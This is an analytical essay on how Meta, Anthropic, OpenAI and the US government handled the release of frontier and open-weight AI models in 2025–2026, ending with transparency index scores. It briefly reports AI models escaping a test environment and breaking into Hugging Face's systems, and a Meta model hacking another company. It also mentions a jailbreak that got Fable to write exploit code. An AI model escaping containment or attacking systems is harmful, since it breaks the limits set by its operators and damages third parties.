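In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. According to *Life After Llama*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta then offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In mid-July the New York Times reported, citing unnamed insiders, that Wang's new laboratory had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead.

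On 30 July Zuckerberg published a letter about "superintelligence", his term for AI that surpasses human ability. He wrote that Meta should share its benefits as broadly as possible but would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune. He gave safety as the reason. When an investor asked about open-sourcing on a call the same day, he also wondered whether publishing very large models would mainly help competitors. He said that Meta had never published everything and that its thinking hadn't changed much.

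The remark to investors is more informative than the letter because it makes Meta look less generous. The timing is also evidence against safety as the main reason, since Meta had just released a model that was behind its rivals and nobody there had reported a dangerous new ability. In December, Bloomberg reported, again citing unnamed sources, that Meta was working on a model it might keep closed and sell access to.

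### Muse Spark comes without weights

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's laboratory, on 8 April 2026. It put the model in its Meta AI assistant but did not release the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, but noted that Zuckerberg had promised "new open source models" in the Muse family the same day. Meta was therefore already planning to release open models when it kept its best one closed. Even so, *Life After Llama* reported that developers who had built products on Llama were worried.

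Meta now had more to protect. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it had rebuilt its training methods over nine months and could match Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Rivals can't learn from published weights how a model was trained, but they can see its architecture and generate unlimited answers to train their own models on. Zuckerberg's claim that publishing gives little away was therefore harder to defend for Muse Spark than for Llama.

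Money was a motive too. Jewish World Review carried a report in August that Meta had begun to prioritise models it "could keep proprietary and charge users for access". But Meta didn't sell general access to Muse Spark at launch, and at the end of April the model was still available only in Meta's own products, with no API. Meta had almost no existing sales for a free download to undercut, so closing its best model was preparation for a future business.

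Wang gave a different explanation, that Muse Spark had proved unsuitable for open release in safety checks. He had said little in public since joining Meta, and Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), a podcast episode from 13 May, was billed as the first time he had spoken about the model. As Meta's chief AI officer, he would have an interest in presenting a commercial decision as a safety decision, but Meta had also published test results that help check his claim.

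### What the safety tests found

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the launch. Meta classes a model as "high risk" if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe such as a chemical or biological attack. Meta's testers couldn't rule this out for Muse Spark without safeguards. They found that it was substantially better than human experts at some biology tasks, including working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. They rated its hacking risk "moderate or lower" because it was well behind the best models. It solved 65% of one set of hacking puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

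With safeguards, Meta judged the biological and chemical risk to be moderate or lower too. It described three kinds of protection:

- The model and the systems around it refuse dangerous requests. In one biology test, the finished product refused 98% of them.
- Meta looks for people who keep trying and deters them.
- Meta studies users' activity over long periods for signs of a plot.

The last two work only on Meta's servers, and anyone with the weights can train refusals away, as OpenAI's researchers had done with gpt-oss. So Meta's reasoning for calling the product safe would not have applied to an open release. Its testers said they left out "malicious fine-tuning scenarios" because they were considering users without access to the weights.

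This partly supports Wang. Meta had shown that it lacked evidence that an open Muse Spark would be safe, but it had not shown through testing that an attacker could do unacceptable harm with the weights. OpenAI had run a similar test on gpt-oss the previous summer, so Meta knew how to do it.

Meta also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on the practical obstacles that someone planning an attack would have to overcome.

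| Obstacles to an attack | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

A higher score means more help to the attacker. Model A, which anyone could already download, scored slightly higher than Muse Spark on biological threats, the same on carrying out an attack, and lower on chemical threats. On marginal-risk reasoning, Meta therefore had a reasonable case for withholding Muse Spark because of chemical weapons, but a weak one because of biological weapons. Muse Spark's scores were for the model as Meta had trained it, and an attacker who removed its refusals might have got more help from it.

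Meta had been moving towards a closed model since the summer of 2025, long before it finished Muse Spark and could test it. The tests may have confirmed the decision, but they probably did not cause it.

### Glimmer and a second essay

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, and by August it was selling access through its own API. It charges developers one cent for each picture its Muse Image model makes. Meta had once justified free models by saying that it didn't sell access.

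On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, and said it would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, in the coming weeks. Meta's engineers had trained Glimmer by distillation from Muse Spark, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. They compressed it from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, small enough for a home computer with one good graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta released Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is more permissive than any Llama licence.

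Glimmer is a small free model that takes few customers from the larger Muse Spark, much as Gemma does with Gemini. Meta's promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 was a bigger step.

Zuckerberg published an essay of about 6,500 words the same day. In 2024 he had explained how free models suited Meta's business, but this essay was mostly about the danger of a few companies controlling powerful AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted "balance of power" 23 times and "open source" 16 times, and found no mention of advertising, which is how Meta makes most of its money. Zuckerberg had also made the argument about power in 2024, but it was more useful to him in 2026 because it applied whether or not Meta sold models.

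Zuckerberg also defended distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). OpenAI and Anthropic had been lobbying the US government for help against companies that distil their models on a large scale. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) interpreted the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from those two companies. A company that is behind has more to gain from learning from its rivals' models than to lose from being copied. Llama 2's licence had forbidden distillation, at a time when Meta's open models were the ones others wanted to copy.

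A Meta model had hacked another company only days before Chan and Ortutay's article appeared, according to its headline. If safety had been Meta's main concern, the incident should have made it more hesitant to release models openly. Zuckerberg did offer one new safeguard. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them.

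### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

Meta had said it would publish weights in the "coming weeks", but it took nine. In that time, it released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and wouldn't say whether it would ever publish that model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It introduced the stronger Muse Wonder on 12 October. Three days later, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it had built from version 1.2.

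Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It was the most capable open-weight model from an American laboratory. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports Meta's comparisons with other models. Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on a test of office-type work, about twice as much as the best American open models in the comparison. On a coding test it scored 76.4, behind Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 85, and models from Alibaba and Z.ai. It beat all of them at choosing the right software tools for a task.

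The licence lets most developers use the model for free. A company that sells access to it needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Moonshot had set the same threshold for K3 that summer. Products built on the model must display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. Meta forbids using the model for military purposes or in critical infrastructure.

| Model | Date | Who may download the weights |
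|---|---|---|
| OPT, largest version | May 2022 | Approved researchers |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers, until the leak |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Almost everyone, except companies with over 700 million monthly users |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | The same, but nobody based in the EU |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Nobody |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Everyone |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Nobody |
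| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Everyone, but larger companies need an agreement to sell access |

Wang explained the difference between the last two by saying that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). A month earlier, Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train advanced models and not release them, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*. Kitson sees a contrast between the two positions. Strictly speaking, they are compatible, because Zuckerberg was complaining about models that the public can't use at all, and a company can release a model as a service without publishing its weights. But a service leaves Meta in control of who uses the model, which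 fits poorly with an essay about the balance of power.

### What changed between spring and October

The model Meta opened was probably more dangerous than the April model it had withheld. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) could no longer rule out high risk in hacking, as well as in chemistry and biology, before safeguards. Version 1.2 came a month later. If Meta had withheld the April model because of its abilities, the same concern would probably have applied more strongly to the model it opened.

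Meta responded with extra safety training. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) said that the model had strong safeguards and met the release thresholds in Meta's risk framework. This training helps against casual misuse, but much less against someone willing to retrain the model. The announcement didn't mention the independent board. It left the detailed results to a separate model card and promised a full evaluation report later, so the public got the weights before the fullest account of the tests.

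The nine-week wait may be better evidence that Meta took safety seriously. If Meta had only been waiting for a newer model to sell, it could have published the weights in early September, when it launched version 1.3. The extra six weeks could have gone to safety training and testing, but they would also fit the engineering work Meta did with Apple to run the model on two desktop computers, or a plan to withhold the weights until Muse Wonder was ready.

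Chinese competition changed more clearly. Moonshot released K3 in July, and Alibaba and Z.ai followed with strong open models in August. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and a new model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. These releases reduced Muse Spark's marginal risk. They also left an obvious gap for a good American open model, which other companies were about to fill. Lambert notes that Reflection and Mistral had announced scores but not yet published weights when Meta released a stronger model.

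Zuckerberg had already promised in April that Meta would return to open models, so none of this explains that decision. But he hadn't said then which models Meta would open, and the summer's Chinese releases may explain why it opened something larger than Glimmer.

US officials were also hardening their attitude to Chinese models. In July they said they had evidence that Moonshot had secretly trained on American models, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions, according to The American Conservative. An American company that worried about losing access to Chinese models would want a domestic replacement. Zuckerberg nevertheless told the Financial Times on 28 July that the government shouldn't ban Chinese models. In his essay, he asked for help for American developers, including with access to training data. Politics gave Meta a good argument and possibly some customers,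 but there is no sign that officials asked it to publish Muse Spark.

European law is a weaker explanation. Kitson suggests that the release takes advantage of an exemption in the EU's AI Act, which spares open-source models some paperwork. But the exemption covers only models with a genuinely open licence and no systemic risk. Glimmer might qualify, though Muse Spark Open probably does not, because its licence restricts who may sell access and what people may use it for, and it is among the most capable open models in the world.

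The largest change was in the models Meta could sell. In April, its only competitive model was Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called the company's most credible yet. By mid-October, Meta had version 1.3 and Muse Wonder for paying customers, so it could give away version 1.2 and still offer those customers something better.

Meta also charges so little for version 1.2 that it would lose few sales by giving away the weights. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* page lists a cheap version for customers who let Meta train on their data, at 10 cents per million tokens sent and 20 cents per million received. A business that sends 500 million tokens a month and receives 100 million would pay $70. Few companies could host the model themselves for less, and the licence lets Meta negotiate with the large hosts that try. When customers do switch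 to the free weights, Meta benefits from the improvements they make.

Meta closed its best model before it had a business selling access and opened a large one after that business had started, the reverse of what Zuckerberg's 2024 argument seemed to predict. His argument still describes part of Meta's behaviour, because advertising pays for the research and lets Meta treat model sales as a side business. But from 2023 to 2025 Meta gave away the best models it released, and since 2026 it has given away models it can already surpass. Safety may have delayed Muse Spark Open and shaped its training, but the choice of which model to open follows Meta's product range more closely than the dangers Meta measured.

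## Restricted releases and government pressure in 2026

Until 2026 the US government let companies such as Meta decide which models to publish. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a branch of the Commerce Department, considered whether to change that. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to monitor the most capable models and be ready to act later.

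In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration announced a rule on exporting the weights of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since restricting those models would achieve little when anyone could download a better one. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before companies would have had to comply. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it encouraged open models and left the decision to release them to developers.

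OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept the weights of their best models private in these years, though no American rule required it. Government pressure began to matter in 2026, and it mostly affected who could use closed models.

### Anthropic chooses who can use Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organizations were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. OpenAI formed a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model.

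Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice. This partly supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, because attackers have to exploit a flaw to break in, whereas defenders can often repair it without exploiting it. But a seven-month lead also means that others would soon have similar models, so the restriction could only give defenders more time to make repairs.

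Anthropic also staged its release of Mythos, but it did so by choosing who could use the model. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps of increasing size and finished by publishing the weights, whereas Anthropic's last step was a paid product. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, noted in July that Anthropic had not released any weights. It has never promised to, so Mythos broke no openness commitment. But Anthropic had been selling its best models to anyone, and now it had one that most customers couldn't buy.

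Anthropic had held back a model before. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up the race between developers. It began offering Claude in 2023, when the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed and ChatGPT was already hugely popular. A company trying to maximise revenue would have had good reason to launch before ChatGPT, although Anthropic was barely a year old in 2022 and may not have been ready to serve millions of people.

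Revenue doesn't explain the Mythos decision well either, since Anthropic was turning away customers. Restricting access did have some commercial benefits. Anthropic and OpenAI often included major business customers in their early-access groups, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. Having fewer users also gives rivals fewer chances to distil a model. But Anthropic could have had most of these benefits while selling Mythos more widely at a high price.

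On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a restricted version. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. It set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small gap in the protection would be less likely to expose anything dangerous. Anthropic had first limited who could use such a model, and now it limited what most people could do with it. Both kinds of limit depend on keeping the model's weights private.

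### A voluntary framework

On 2 June, a week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough for the framework to cover. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing.

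The White House had nearly signed a similar order in May, but postponed the event after inviting the heads of AI companies (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). According to BGR (2026), the draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14. The companies therefore won a shorter wait than the draft allowed, and formally they could still refuse to take part.

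### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, three days after launching them.

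The 2025 rule would have controlled exports of model weights, whereas this directive restricted people who sent requests to Anthropic's servers and never held the weights. It was also far easier to enforce than any order about an open-weight model, because Anthropic could shut off its servers the same evening.

The government feared that users could jailbreak Fable, meaning trick it into ignoring its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

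Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models tested on the exploit could write the code, including Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, and withdrawing Fable left attackers with much the same help as before. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. But it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre thought Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong, a claim the department could easily have contradicted.

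*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in Transformer, suggested that officials weren't seriously frightened by the model and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The timing is suspicious, but the government may have resorted to an order simply because asking had failed. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Politico had reported that Amodei resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

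On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day, after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, computing power for research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

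These promises gave officials much of what a licensing law might have. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off. So government pressure and revenue both gave it reason to cooperate. Anthropic had nevertheless written on the evening of the ban, when it had little to gain from saying so, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

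### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed. The Information reported that Altman told his staff this was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

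Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the limit as voluntary, but DW quoted the company as saying it didn't want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default. Nobody forced OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen what happened when Anthropic refused a similar request, and refusing had become much riskier. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence that it thought GPT-5.6 was too dangerous for a normal launch.

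| Model | Restricted from | Who decided | Who kept access | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Anthropic | Selected organizations | Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | Commerce Department | Nobody | 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5, already limited to partners | 12 June | Commerce Department | Nobody until 26 June | Over 100 US organizations from 26 June |
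| GPT-5.6 | Late June | OpenAI, at the White House's request | A small group of partners | 9 July |

On 8 July OpenAI confirmed that it would release GPT-5.6 to everyone the next day. A White House official objected to reports that the administration had cleared the release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nine days later CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now deciding which organizations could use the newest models first, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

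Critics from different parts of the political spectrum thought the government had created a licensing system without admitting it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours new technology, treats the handling of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof of a prediction its author made when Trump signed the order. The progressive Center for American Progress later made the same charge in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. They are right about the practical effect in June. The legal difference still matters, because a company that refuses a licensing authority breaks the law, whereas one that refuses a request can only guess what officials will do next.

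In late June 2026, most customers could not use Anthropic's or OpenAI's best models. No foreign rival had caused this, as would be expected if government pressure were the cause. But government pressure explains only a few weeks of restricted access, since neither company had been about to publish the weights.

### Kimi K3 and talk of a ban

On Thursday 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Officials who could switch off Fable with a letter could only try to stop Americans from using K3.

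On Sunday 19 July David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The next day Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered four ways of discouraging or blocking them in 2025:

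- The Commerce Department could have put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, so that American companies would need a licence to deal with them.
- Security agencies could have published a warning about Chinese models.
- The White House could have allowed companies to host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- Commerce could have used its powers over supply chains.

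Colleagues who feared slowing innovation had stopped all four. Some of those colleagues had since left.

On Tuesday Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said the government could sanction foreign developers that stole from American companies through distillation. On Wednesday Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* described the two companies as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The headline went further than either company's statements. Amodei had argued that developers can't update or revoke a model after publishing it. An OpenAI spokesperson wanted a national framework for evaluating models, but added that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". In the article, neither called for a ban.

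By Thursday 23 July Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Fable. Fable had been public for only about 18 days before K3 appeared: three days before it was withdrawn and about two weeks after it returned. Masnick wrote that several people he spoke to couldn't see how Moonshot could have copied it in that time. But Moonshot could have used older Claude models, so the short period casts more doubt on the claim that it copied Fable than on the claim that it used distillation at all.

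The same Thursday, British and American government testers published a joint evaluation that found K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. This weakened the case for treating K3 as an urgent cybersecurity threat, and officials focused on the alleged theft. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), officials were now defending open-weight models and ordinary distillation while threatening companies that secretly distilled American models on a large scale.

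### The industry letter and the late signatures

On 24 July Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, published a letter with 24 other signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) described Nvidia and Microsoft as its joint leaders. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026) asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power. It concedes that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws only in models they can examine.

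Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. This is true only of models they built themselves, since Microsoft sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Even by that standard, Meta is a doubtful case because it had kept Muse Spark's weights private and was selling access to the model by August. Still, the most obvious absences were OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all depended on selling closed models.

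OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed the letter over the weekend, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). No new finding about the safety of open models came out in those two days. Masnick thought the companies reconsidered because attention had shifted to their absence. The letter didn't oblige anyone to publish anything, and OpenAI and Google already offered smaller open-weight models beside their paid ones. Their signatures show that the two companies didn't want to be seen opposing open weights, but not that either planned to release more of them.

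In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei explained why he hadn't signed. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, which it could do without publishing anything. He also worried about criminals using open models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but pointed out that such people "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". If the US government barred Airbnb from using a Chinese model, for example, a criminal gang abroad could still download it.

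His disagreement with the letter was narrower than the public argument suggested.

| Question | Industry letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should the US ban open weights? | No | No |
| What should it do about distillation? | Act against unlawful cases, but protect the technique | Crack down on industrial-scale operations |
| Do open weights make AI safer? | They may be one of the most important ways to do so | Unclear, so test each capable model |
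| Should testing be mandatory? | No such proposal | Yes, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| What about chips? | More computing for start-ups and researchers | Stop selling powerful chips to China |

An incident that month supported the letter's argument about defence. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, Hugging Face analysed records of the attack with open models on its own machines because closed models' security filters blocked the work. The attacking models were also closed, which shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent every accident.

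Open models could help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity but do the opposite in biology. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days. Amodei feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Neither the letter nor Amodei's statement contains measurements that would show whether this difference holds.

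### Did the safety argument protect closed companies?

Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety to get rid of cheaper competitors. Anthropic clearly had a financial interest in restricting them, as it was charging high prices for closed models and preparing to sell shares. A source close to the administration also told Axios that leading laboratories "or their allies" came to officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. This allegation is serious, but it comes from one anonymous person and doesn't identify the companies, so it doesn't refute Amodei's denial.

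Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and wrote that this "has never been my goal". His opposition to the ban went against Anthropic's immediate commercial interest, which makes it more believable. But by 27 July, opposing it carried little risk for him, because the White House was already defending open weights and most of the industry had signed the letter.

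Masnick argued that Anthropic's alternatives would do much the same damage as a ban. He thought distillation was a normal way of learning from other people's work, and found it hypocritical for Anthropic to complain after paying a large settlement over pirated books. Preventing distillation would leave many open models weaker. Mandatory testing could also favour closed models, even if everyone faced the same rules. Only the developer of a closed model could count its filters and monitoring as protection, so two models with identical abilities could get different results.

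Amodei would reply that the difference in danger is real, and he is right about that. Meta relied on the same distinction when it judged Muse Spark safe as a product without testing what attackers could do with its weights. A fair safety test can therefore still help the companies that sell closed models, and the benefit to Anthropic doesn't show that its concern is false. Anthropic's opponents also had something to gain. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build and run models.

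Constantin accused Anthropic of inconsistency because it had defended Fable in June with an argument like the letter's. Anthropic had objected to an order based on a minor jailbreak when other models could do the same things. That argument does resemble the case for not restricting an open model that adds little marginal risk. But Anthropic also stressed in June that it could monitor Fable and shut down successful attacks, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do. Anthropic can consistently apply the marginal-risk argument to both kinds of model and the monitoring argument only to its own.

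Anthropic's releases are better evidence of its motives than the July statement. It limited the sale of Mythos before any official required it to, and it delayed the first Claude when it could have released it before ChatGPT. Safety concerns probably affected both decisions. But Anthropic might not publish weights even if it thought doing so was safe, since it has not released even a small model like those Google and OpenAI give away.

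### How the ban debate ended

The administration never imposed the ban. In early August it finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June, but didn't publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the text explicitly stated that none of its provisions should restrict open models after their release. Officials left Chinese models for separate negotiations.

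Many people had expected tougher action against Chinese AI companies. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the US government seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. By 20 November, the government still hadn't restricted or punished any Chinese AI company, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Officials were instead discussing whether to make American companies state on their websites which Chinese models they used. Reuters' sources said the aim was to discourage use of the models without angering the industry or Beijing.

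The administration wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing even before the letter. In June, before K3 came out, a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration had held off for that reason, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The White House had also begun defending open weights by the day Nvidia published the letter. The letter may have made a ban politically harder, but diplomacy and the administration's own dislike of regulation would probably have been serious obstacles without it.

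A ban would also have hurt American users. Airbnb's customer service agent used Alibaba's Qwen, and the programming tool Cursor had built one of its models on a version of Kimi. Even a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, the government can act only at certain chokepoints. It could put pressure on a large hosting company much more easily than on a programmer who already had the weights.

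Congress remained worried about Chinese models. In a joint report with the select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared them with the cheap Huawei equipment that American phone companies bought despite a 2012 warning and later had to remove at public expense. The report's first recommendation was to build an American alternative. Although Meta had by then released Muse Glimmer and a much larger open model, the committees concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers wanted.

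By November, US policy had moved closer to two of Amodei's three proposals. A new Commerce Department rule and a clampdown by American laboratories were making it harder for Chinese developers to get chips and to learn from American models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access*. Americans could still download any Chinese model, but Chinese companies might have fewer strong models to release.

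## Evidence across companies: transparency scores, market position and models of release

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developers each changed what they shared in different circumstances, so no single company's history can show whether companies in the same position usually act alike. Comparing companies can help. Researchers have scored how much companies disclose, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and modelled who gains when a developer withholds a model.

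### What the transparency index scores

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a company one point for each of 100 items it adequately discloses about itself and its flagship model. In the latest edition, 34 items concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its tests, and 36 concern how people use it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025.

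| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Weights of its 2025 flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | Public |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | Private |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Public |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Private |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Private |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Private |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Private |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | Not scored | 32 | Public |
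| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Public |
| Alibaba | Not scored | Not scored | 26 | Public |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | Private |
| Midjourney and xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 each | Private |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 | |

The averages exaggerate both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to fill in their own reports, and many disclosed information they had never published. In 2025 the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 items and made others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

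Some companies did become more secretive, though. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 and didn't name a provider in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Mistral lost all 15 of its points for data, computing and methods after its flagship changed from an open model to a closed one. Part of Mistral's drop may have come from not writing its own transparency report in 2025, since companies that left this to the researchers scored about half as much as the others.

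### Public weights, private methods

The five companies whose flagship models are open-weight averaged 50 points for transparency in 2025, and the eight with closed flagships averaged 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. The closed companies also average 30 if Writer is excluded.

Companies that publish their models' weights disclose different things from those that don't. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned 75% of the points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design, while OpenAI and Google earned none. A company can hardly hide these facts once it publishes the weights. On risks, OpenAI and Anthropic earned 60% of the points, DeepSeek and Meta 20%, and Alibaba none. Almost all the companies were secretive about training data, and only IBM described its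 data well enough for outsiders to replicate it.
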